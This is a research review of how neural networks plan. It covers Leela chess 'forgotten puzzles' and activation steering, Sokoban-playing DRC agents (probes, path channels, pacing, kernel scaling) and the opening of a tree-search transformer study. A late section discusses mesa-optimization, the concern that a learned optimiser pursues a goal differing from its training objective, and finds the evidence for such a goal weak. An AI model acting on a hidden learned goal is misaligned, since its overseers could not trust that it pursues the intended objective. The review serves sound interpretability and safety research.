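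Leela's average estimate of winning is only 21.6% on the puzzle position and rises to 75.6% after the correct move. In the mate in two, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Leela gives the win a high probability only after the correct move has been played, so the 97.0% is not evidence of a contradiction within a single pass. On the original position, both outputs are consistent with Leela probably missing the win.

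### Training did not ask for the wrong move

Leela learned by imitating a tree search, but its mistakes on the forgotten puzzles don't seem to be copied from that search. The researchers ran the search from Leela's training on each of these puzzles. The training target is the share of the search's visits that each move receives. The correct move received 93.1% of visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution.

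In most forgotten puzzles, the last feed-forward step displaces the correct move. That move ranks first in 43.7% of these puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step, but in none after the feed-forward step that follows. Removing the last layer would still do more harm than good, because layer 13's output is closer to the training target than the full network's in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

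The complete chess engine corrects most of these errors, because its tree search examines the position after the winning move. It finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

### A preference for safe play

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. The researchers think the late layers have learned a general preference for safe play, which helps Leela in most games but leads to mistakes when the winning move looks reckless.

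To measure such preferences, they borrowed concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. Each concept c, such as the safety of one's own king, assigns a number to a position. A layer's preference for the concept is the change it would expect from its own choice of move:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. The researchers averaged the result over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers tend to favour moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put increasing weight on moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

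This shift alone does not explain the forgotten puzzles. The late layers also play much better, and better play may simply be more careful, so the researchers tried to change the preference directly.

### Steering against safe play

For each concept and layer, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that concept. They averaged this direction over ordinary game positions, without using any puzzles, and added it to all 64 squares:

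h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the concept. The researchers chose α on half of the 10,000 general puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits.

The best result came from reducing the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats at layer 13, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random vectors, each with its strength chosen in the same way, did substantially worse on average, so the gain depends on the vector's direction. The best setting was α = −0.5, which adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. With this setting, Leela solved 519 new puzzles on the full set but failed 129 that it had solved before.

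With this setting, steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten dataset, excluding the 53 puzzles it shared with the general set. The test is fair in that none of the remaining puzzles had influenced the choice of setting. But Leela fails all of them without steering, so steering could not make the results worse. The 129 regressions are a better measure of the harm steering can do, though they also come from puzzles, where bold moves usually work. Steering would presumably do more harm in ordinary games.

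Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the vector must do more than restore solutions that later layers had rejected. It may simply make forcing moves more likely. The researchers examined a version of this objection, that a concept works only because it identifies captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that identify such moves well do tend to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But all four safety-related concepts steer better than that relationship predicts, though the safety of Leela's own king does so only slightly.

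An experiment early in the network, at layer 2, supports an override more directly. Steering, this time towards exposing the opponent's king, recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. About three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the last layer. If steering had mainly helped Leela find better solutions, more of the gain should have appeared earlier.

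### The missing mechanism

Four other Leela networks also forget puzzles, but the researchers ran the causal experiments on only one. Stockfish's concepts are stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and they evaluate only the position one move ahead. The paper doesn't explain how the last layer carries out the override. The evidence that a preference for safe play contributes is good, but it doesn't show that this preference is the main cause in most forgotten puzzles.

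Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar mistake by another Leela network, BT4, in more detail. They trained simpler substitutes for the network's attention and feed-forward steps. These substitutes break the computation into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as an opposing knight. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture.

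The cause appears to be White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raises the mating move to 91.7%, and leaving it on the board but zeroing the feature that detects it raises the move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn.

The steps between the pawn and the choice of move are less clear. A later feature seems to register whether the queen is protected, but steering against it raised the mating move's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. The pawn feature is also in the first layer, and the study did not test whether late layers displace a solution that earlier ones had found. The study shows that a defensive feature can suppress a winning move in one position, which is compatible with the proposed override but does not show where in the network it would occur.

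## Sokoban agents that improve with extra thinking steps

Leela processes each position in a single pass, so researchers can't test whether more time improves its choice. They can test this with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and can keep updating it while the input stays the same. The best-understood example is an agent that plays Sokoban. If this agent plans, extra time before its first move should improve both its play and the plan that a probe reads from its memory.

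The standard research levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares, some of them walls. The player can push one box at a time but can never pull. A box in a corner stays there, and a box in the wrong corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. Putting the nearest box on the nearest target can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. Deciding whether an arbitrary level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level efficiently.

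### The DRC agent

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Their architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. The layers are convolutional, so they update each square's memory from its immediate surroundings, using the same weights at every square. A pooled summary of the whole board also feeds into each update. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them all three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a "tick". The memory carries over from one move to the next.

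The training was model-free, meaning that the agent had no explicit model of how the game works and was not trained to predict the next board. It received rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. If it learned what pushes lead to, it did so only because this helped it earn rewards.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen ordinary levels. A ResNet, which is a deep network without memory, solved 96%, and an agent with an explicit model of the game solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

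### What extra time does

To give the agent extra time, the researchers override its first few actions so that nothing on the board moves. At each of these thinking steps, the network sees the same board again and runs three more ticks. Guez and colleagues found that with up to ten thinking steps, DRC agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, defined as those a smaller trained agent had failed ten times. A recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not improve, though it was also a much weaker player.

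Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and report that six thinking steps raised its success rate from about 77% by a net 4.7 percentage points. The agent newly solved 6.87% of levels and newly failed 2.23%, a difference of 4.64 points. A later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues gives the same 4.7% for ten presentations of the first board, but the level-by-level breakdown is for six steps. The success rate falls slightly beyond 16 steps, and the agent solves one larger level with up to 16 steps but fails it with 32.

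The extra time seems to prevent hasty first moves. In levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps, it places its first box about four steps too early when it doesn't have them. Levels that need more thinking steps also tend to have longer solutions.

Bush and colleagues built levels to test this directly. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent has to move that box out of the way instead so that it can reach the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

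We would expect this if the agent searched back from the end of the corridor, but it isn't conclusive. Most information in this network travels a few squares per tick, so a simple signal that a box remains at the far end would also take longer to arrive. The decoded plans give more specific evidence. In five examples with long corridors, a planned path grows backwards from the far box, and the agent's plan for the near box changes once that path reaches the entrance.

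### Reading a route from each square

Bush and colleagues decoded these plans with the square-by-square box probe described earlier and a second probe of the same kind, which predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter a square. For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave it would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

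F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. Averaging F1 over the five possible answers gives each the same weight, however rare it is. The averages for the agent's third layer and for the raw board are:

| Probe input | Box direction, from memory | Box direction, from raw board | Agent direction, from memory | Agent direction, from raw board |
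|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The agent's memory at a single square contains much of the information about that square's future. The raw board is a weak baseline for comparison, because a single square of it shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The one-square baseline never correctly predicts "up", "down" or "left". Even with nine squares, a linear probe cannot locate the nearest target if it lies outside them. A stronger baseline would apply a simple rule to the whole board, such as sending each box along the shortest open route to the nearest target. On easy levels, such a rule would probably get many directions right without using the agent's memory.

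Bush and colleagues also tried the more obvious target for a lookahead probe, the action the agent will take a given number of steps from now. These probes had access to a layer's entire memory and 64 times as many weights, yet they predicted actions one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board did. The agent seems to store the routes it plans to use without storing when it will take each step. A researcher who had tried only these probes might have concluded that the agent hardly looks ahead.

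A recent experiment suggests that this is an easy mistake to make. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their findings. Their multi-agent system recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings, and did better on probing than on interventions. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, and their records suggest that a poor early choice of probe targets held them back. This is not an independent replication, since Chung is an author of both papers and the 2025 paper may have been in the language models' training data.

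### Plans that improve before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues tested whether extra time improves the plan itself by holding the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and applying the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 scores for both box and agent directions rose over those ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their agent, and the decoded routes also grew longer.

A rise in these scores means that the decoded plan is settling towards what the agent later does, which would also happen if the agent settled on a bad plan. The higher success rate is the evidence that the plans also get better.

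Bush and colleagues then saved a copy of the agent after every million of its first 50 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode its plans and how many extra medium levels it solved with five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. But almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so the correlation is only modest evidence that the extra steps help by improving the decoded plans.

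The link may also weaken later in training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the benefit of thinking steps on medium levels grew until about 200 million training steps and then slowly declined, although the agent kept improving at the game. They speculate that it had learned to decide for itself when to take more time.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

In the first set of levels that Bush and colleagues made for steering, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second set, it can push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. Without steering, it takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

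Steering at the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of trials for walking and 80.6% for pushing. Random vectors of similar length succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. The 27.8% averages five sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some sets must have worked far more often than others. With only two routes, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the long one. The pushing levels are the more convincing test because random vectors rarely succeeded there.

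Much of the effect came from blocking the short route. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and only encouraged the long route, success fell in both sets, but much more for walking. The agent's choice of path seems to depend heavily on which squares it has ruled out. The decoded plans in the published examples do switch to the long route within four steps, as expected if steering changes the plan and not just the next move.

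Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards better play. They used 200 levels like the corridor puzzles, none of which the agent solves without thinking steps. Adding a direction vector at the corridor entrance, at the nearby box or at both made the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The vectors are unlikely to have worked merely by damaging the network, because damage can easily cause a detour but is much less likely to make the agent solve a puzzle.

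At the second layer, marking the agent's path into the corridor worked well, but marking the box's direction did no better than a random vector. At the third layer, marking the box worked much better than marking the path.

### Decodable information with little causal effect

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on hard levels from the standard set instead of hand-built ones, and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their probes read all three layers at once. The box-direction probe correctly predicted over 90% of the agent's box moves 50 steps in advance. That figure excludes predictions of moves that never happened. The probe's F1, which includes them, was 86.4%.

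The researchers then edited the memory with the minimal steering method described earlier and measured how often the agent's action changed as intended. They also report a best case, which tries all three alternatives to the original prediction and counts a success if any of them works. The last column below shows the calculated best case if the three attempts succeeded independently at the average rate.

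| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average causal effect | Best case | Expected from three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Which target the agent fills next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

The probes differ much more in causal effect than in accuracy. The box-direction probe's F1 is only about 14 points higher than the agent-direction probe's, but its average effect is seven times as large. The next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe but has a smaller effect, so ranking the probes by accuracy doesn't rank them by effect.

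Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist edits that would leave a box stuck against a wall. The agent may well resist such edits, but the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is not evidence that it does, because three attempts would produce about that much improvement even if it didn't.

The 7.1% for agent direction seems to contradict the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved with the same kind of information. The two experiments differ in several ways:

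- Bush and colleagues steered the agent while it was walking freely towards the boxes. In ordinary play it is often pushing a box, and the plan for the box then largely determines where the agent goes. The later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues explains that agent-movement information has a causal effect only when the agent isn't pushing, and that their tests did not separate the two situations.
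- Bush and colleagues edited several squares, blocked the alternative route and repeated the edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. They suggest that the rest of the memory still held the old plan, which contradicted the edit.
- The hand-built levels offered a second workable route. In a hard level, the alternative move is often a mistake.

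The agent does follow edits to its agent-direction information when nothing competes with them. In a simple level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could choose the agent's path by editing this information on the first step. So we cannot conclude from the 7.1% that the agent ignores the information, or from the 98.8% that the information usually governs what the agent does. The measured effect can change greatly with the edit and the situations in which it is tested.

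Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to steer. Bush and colleagues trained another DRC agent, with nine layers and one tick per step. Their probes decoded its box plans slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering the boxes worked much better at layer 6. They suggest that several layers hold a copy of the plan and only one changes it.

### Pacing to gain time

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that the agent does this because it has no action for standing still, and circling gives the network more ticks of computation before it has to push a box. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

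If pacing is a substitute for thinking steps, providing those steps should make it unnecessary. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the ordinary training levels.

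They also retrained the agent with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the agent stood still more and walked in circles less, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training rewards the delay itself.

The probe results give some support to this account. At the start of a cycle, the box-direction probe's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not cycling. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points otherwise. However, plans that start worse have more room to improve, so the lower starting point alone could explain the faster rise.

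The researchers call the pacing purposeful, which is justified if it means that training favoured pacing because the extra time helps. There is less evidence that the agent represents pacing as something it is doing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 of 31%, not much better than the 13% from always answering yes. The agent might also wander because its plan has not settled on a direction. In the simple level with two equally good paths, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Thinking steps would reduce this kind of indecision too, so the replacement tests can't distinguish it from a learned strategy of waiting. The retraining experiment is better evidence for the strategy.

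### Is the agent searching?

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's method as a parallel, bidirectional search. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they meet. The agent also drops routes that won't work. For example, it may first plan to push a box through a short corridor, then switch to a longer route because it could never get behind the box to push it. When two boxes have routes to the same target, the agent often gives one of them a new destination.

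The process also works in unfamiliar conditions. In levels from which the researchers had removed the agent, the decoded routes still joined boxes to targets. The network must be working out these routes from the layout, since there were no agent moves to predict. The agent found another route when a new wall blocked the planned one, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it changed its plan in only three of the five published examples.

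Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the plan changes over time, but concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the strict sense defined earlier. They used a value probe, which predicts the agent's own estimate of its future reward, to look for scores attached to competing plans. A probe on the whole board explained over 97% of the variation in that estimate, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, and the researchers found no pattern in them that looked like separate values for separate plans.

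They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. If the agent worked in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions. They found no clear correlation between the two.

Neither failure is strong evidence against search. The agent could compare routes by something other than expected reward, such as whether they reach a target, and a value probe would not detect this. A* examines complete board positions one after another. Different levels would be hard for a process that extended many routes at once from both ends, so its effort need not match that of A*.

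The evidence for search has a similar weakness. Bush and colleagues chose their examples from hand-built levels, and a route that grows until it hits an obstacle and then fades would look much like a plan that the agent had evaluated and rejected. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a level in which the agent puts one box on a target, replaces it with another and repeats this indefinitely. Such failures are rare, but an agent that reliably compared complete plans should avoid them, because two boxes cannot share a target. The AI research agents in Du and Chung's experiment did not arrive at the bidirectional account either, though the later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues finds support for it in the network's weights.

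The two groups agree on most of what they observed, and they disagree mainly about whether discarding a blocked route counts as evaluating a plan.

### A comparison network without memory

Both groups also studied a ResNet, which has no memory between steps. Extra thinking steps can't help it, because it would repeat the same computation on the same board.

The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3). A box-direction probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC agent, though on easier levels. The probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The scores are similar because a probe measures how well the activations predict the network's own moves, including its mistakes. The decoded plan improved through the early and middle layers but not from one step to the next. The researchers conclude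 that the ResNet causally represents its plan, but they report only prediction results for it and no interventions.

Bush and colleagues did intervene on a different ResNet, with 24 blocks of layers. Probes decoded the box plans more and more accurately until about layer 10, and the agent's path until about layer 16, which suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go. Steering worked very well at the first layer in both sets of levels, even though the probes were more accurate at later layers. In two of four example levels, the network had a workable plan by layer 10.

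A network can represent a plan without benefiting much from thinking steps. A DRC agent with one layer and nine ticks per step solved only 0.8% more medium levels with five thinking steps, although probes decoded its plans well and steering changed its routes. In these networks, the benefit from extra time depends on the architecture and on how much the agent has already computed before its first move, so a small benefit is weak evidence about whether the agent has a plan.

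## Checking the Sokoban probes against the network's weights

A probe can show that the route in a Sokoban agent's memory changes while the agent stands still, but not what changes it. This is partly why two groups that studied similar agents disagreed about whether dropping a blocked route counts as evaluating it. The network's weights can explain more of the change because they determine how each part of the memory affects the others. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of this process through the weights of their DRC(3,3) agent. We can use their account to check whether the earlier probes read the plan itself or only something correlated with it.

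### Path channels

Each of the three layers of the agent's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so each channel forms a map of the level, and there are 96 channels in total. The researchers found that many channels record future moves, and they call these path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. A route down and then right appears as a column of active squares in a box-down channel and continues as a row in a box-right channel.

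Of the 96 channels, 59 hold the plan. Of these, 20 record box movements in one direction, 10 record agent movements and 29 combine several directions. Another 8 channels hold the agent's next action, 8 mark targets and other objects, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent needs both when a box will pass through the same square twice. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then a short-term channel stores it. The memory therefore contains only coarse information about timing. This fits the earlier finding that probes for the action an exact number of steps ahead barely beat the raw-board baseline.

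The labels are approximate. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activation at a square from what the square currently contains and which moves will happen there. For the box channels, the average correlation between predicted and true activation was 0.66, compared with 0.21 when they left out the future moves. Even with the future moves included, the predictions account for less than half of the variation. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot capture an activation that builds up gradually or one that represents a rejected route.

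### How the network builds a route

Each layer uses small grids of weights, called kernels, to update a square based on its surroundings. For example, the kernel from a box-right channel to itself sets how much the channel's activity at one square adds to its activity at neighbouring squares.

Kernels that read the board detect boxes and targets, then activate squares a short way ahead of each box and a short way behind each target, relative to the channel's direction. The network therefore starts routes from both ends, with some fragments leading away from boxes and others leading into targets.

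Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments one square at a time. In a box-right channel, a forward kernel activates the square to the right of an active one, which continues a route from a box. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, which traces a route back from a target. Other kernels create turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

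These kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, since a box pushed to the right moves one square to the right. The researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model, a model of what each action leads to. The agent's training did not directly require such a model.

The network stops the extension at walls and targets by adding negative values to the path channels at those squares. These values also remove dead ends. When a route from a box runs into a wall, the backward kernel carries the negative value back along the route and erases its last few squares, so another route can grow from an earlier point. The researchers call this backtracking.

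Short-term box channels for different directions also inhibit each other at each square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Long-term channels are not involved in this inhibition, so the network can keep a later plan for a square without disturbing the current one.

The box's route then determines the agent's. One kernel copies activity from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel, shifted one square up, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. This helps explain why the earlier probes for the agent's direction had so little effect while the agent was pushing. An edit to the agent's path would compete with the box's path, which the network keeps copying into the agent's channels.

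### Two routes for one box

The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes start with similar activations. At the square where the box stands, the box-down and box-right channels inhibit each other, and box-down has a slight lead. As box-down weakens box-right, box-right inhibits box-down less, so the lead grows. The right-then-down route fades within the first two steps.

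When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the inhibition selects the route, at least in this level.

Another experiment tested how the network chooses between routes of different lengths. The researchers placed two unfinished routes directly in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each had two squares left, the network chose the longer route, because the straight-line kernels brought that route to the target with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

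The network seems to pick whichever route connects soonest and most strongly, without comparing route lengths. Routes grow one square at a time, so in ordinary play the shorter route usually connects first, and the network appears to select for short length. Only an artificial starting state revealed the difference between selecting the shortest route and selecting the one that connects soonest and most strongly.

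### Turning a wall's negative value positive

The researchers tested the backtracking on a level where the first route leads to a wall. Normally, the negative values there erase the route and the network finds another. When the researchers made those values positive, the network kept the route and tried to join it to the target through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when a route's activation fell by more than half in one step just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers note that negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from heuristics for avoiding stuck boxes.

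The evidence is therefore strong for distant parts of a plan and weaker for the next few moves. Because the researchers selected moments that already looked like backtracking, the percentages don't measure how much of the network's pruning works this way.

### Removing the stored plan

When the researchers used the ablation described earlier to remove what all 59 path channels had carried over from previous steps, the agent's success rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

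The 59 channels could matter more just because there are more of them, so the researchers also ablated a random 37 of the 59. This cut the success rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as ablating the 37 channels outside that group. The agent clearly relies on its stored routes, though it can still solve some levels by planning from scratch at every step. The result also suggests that the 21 unexplained channels carry little essential information from one step to the next. They might still contribute to the computation within a step, which this ablation leaves intact.

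### Were the probes reading the plan?

The researchers then changed the path channels directly and measured how often the agent moved as intended. They compared the results with those of the probes from Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier paper:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, active across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, active at particular squares | 98.9% |
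| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels work almost perfectly, but they come at the end of the computation, when the agent has nearly chosen its move. The other five rows are the important ones for the plan itself. The box probe does nearly as well as the box channels, but the agent probe does much worse than the agent channels.

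The two probe scores are the earlier paper's best-case figures, which allow three attempts. The averages for single attempts were 49.3% and 7.1%. If the channel scores also allow three attempts, the box channels beat the box probe by about 4 percentage points. If they come from single attempts, the fair comparison is with the probe's single-attempt average, and the difference is 37 points. The channels are better at changing the agent's path in both cases.

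Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed channels that cause the agent's moves with channels that merely correlate with them. Training rewards a probe for accurate prediction, so it can give weight to any channel that helps, whether or not the network acts on that channel. This does no harm to the reading, but it weakens the edit. To raise the probe's score by δ, the minimal steering method changes channel i by

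Δhᵢ = δ · pᵢ / ‖p‖²

where pᵢ is the probe's weight on that channel. Suppose two channels always have the same value, the probe gives each a weight of 1, and the network acts on only one of them. Each channel then changes by δ/2. The probe's score rises by the full δ, but the channel that matters has moved only half as far as it would if the probe had read that channel alone.

The network contains something close to this example. Besides the 96 channels, called the hidden state, its memory includes a second set of very similar-looking numbers called the cell state. Performance fell by 21% when the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, but the agent solved no levels when they did the same to the hidden state. The earlier probes read both sets, and edits made with those probes changed both.

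The probes may also be weak because many path channels are shifted, so they record a move one or two squares away from where it will happen. The researchers corrected for this when they labelled the channels, but the earlier probes read and edited only the square itself, so they would have missed some of the relevant activity. To separate the two explanations, one could retrain the probes on the path channels alone, with the shifts corrected, and see how much their effect improves.

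A single well-chosen channel predicts the next move about as well as a probe on the whole hidden state. In the earlier paper, the F1 score for "left" was 85.1% from one channel and 85.0% from the probe. For "right", the scores were 91.7% and 92.2%. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are easier to interpret, and the best single channels beat those features by 5.9 points on average.

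The weights also suggest that some of the box probe's errors are correct readings of routes the agent later abandons. The path channels hold routes that the network later rejects, but the probe's target is always the route the agent ends up taking. Similarly, in Leela's forgotten puzzles, a probe could correctly read what the network had computed and still fail to predict what it would do.

### Levels larger than any in training

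A good account of a mechanism should help explain the network's failures. The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. To run it on larger boards, the researchers replaced its final stage, which accepts only the original size, with a small probe that reads the next action from the agent's memory. The agent then solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had.

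This happens because activation in the path channels fades as a route grows, and after 10 to 15 squares too little is left to extend it. Training never required routes between boxes and targets that far apart. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of a level that requires backtracking. Without the change, it had solved the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

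A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose each new square receives 80% of the previous square's activation, so that 11% remains after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.4 instead would give 112%, and the activation would grow without limit. The real network limits its activations, but it also became unstable at 1.4. The plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

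This is good evidence that fading routes cause the failures, but the researchers may not have identified all the kernels responsible. The method worked less well when they scaled only the kernels of the path channels, which are supposed to hold the plan.

### Four more training runs

The researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four developed short-term and long-term path channels, and kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards. Most also developed mutual inhibition between directions. The automatic method is imperfect, and on the original agent it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7% against the researchers' own labels.

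The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run. But all five agents share an architecture that passes information between neighbouring squares, which makes growing routes square by square a natural solution. The ResNet also represents its plan, but might compute it differently.

### Gaps in the explanation

The tidy forward and backward kernels are averages over many channels. Most individual kernels between box-down channels do not show this pattern, so the explanation may describe the kernels' combined effect better than what each one does.

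The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides which box to move next. It sometimes pushes one box, leaves it to push another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. This is a large gap because box order is a major part of what makes Sokoban difficult. The researchers can only partly explain how the network chooses a route. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch routes for no apparent reason.

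### Search, value and mesa-optimization

A route's activation is both the plan and its score. That may be why the earlier value probes detected no separate scores for competing plans, which is partly why the researchers doubted that the agent searches.

For the route of a single box, the network does everything the strict definition of search requires. It grows several routes, its kernels predict where each push leads, obstacles weaken the routes that fail, and inhibition selects one of the routes. Its evaluation is weak, since it mostly amounts to checking whether a route connects. It seems reasonable to call this a simple search for routes. There is much less evidence that the network searches over complete solutions, in which the route of one box affects the others.

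Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further and compare the path activations to a value function, which estimates the future reward from a position or plan. The activations favour routes that work over routes that fail, and they determine which route the agent takes, but they do not measure reward very well. In the experiment with planted routes, the network chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one. At 0.1 points per step, the six extra pushes would lose 0.6 points, compared with the 1 point gained for placing a box and 10 for finishing the level. The team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function", which is closer to the evidence.

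The slides and the paper also present the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. The concern is that the learned goal could differ from the one used in training. The paper gives path length as a harmless example, since training penalised every step but the path channels do not represent how long a route is.

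Earlier work from FAR AI, the researchers' organisation, was more cautious about what the label implies. *Pacing outside the box* called this kind of Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer, but added that it might not behave as a utility maximiser. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network that works back from a maze's dead ends, marking them negative until only the path between two points remains. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" but says its range of goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable networks.

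The Sokoban agent likewise counts as an optimiser if an optimiser only has to generate alternatives and select among them by a learned criterion. But the agent's criterion is built into the kernels that draw the routes, and the only goal anyone has found in them is to connect boxes to targets. Researchers have not shown that the agent has a goal it could pursue by other means, or one they could replace without disrupting the planning. The case for a learned search is therefore considerably stronger than for a learned goal of the kind that makes mesa-optimization a safety concern.

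## A small transformer that finds paths in trees

The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied builds its path only backward from the goal, whereas the Sokoban agent builds its routes from both ends. The researchers can trace most of the transformer's backward search layer by layer.

### The task

Each problem is a binary tree with 16 randomly numbered nodes. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child. It then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

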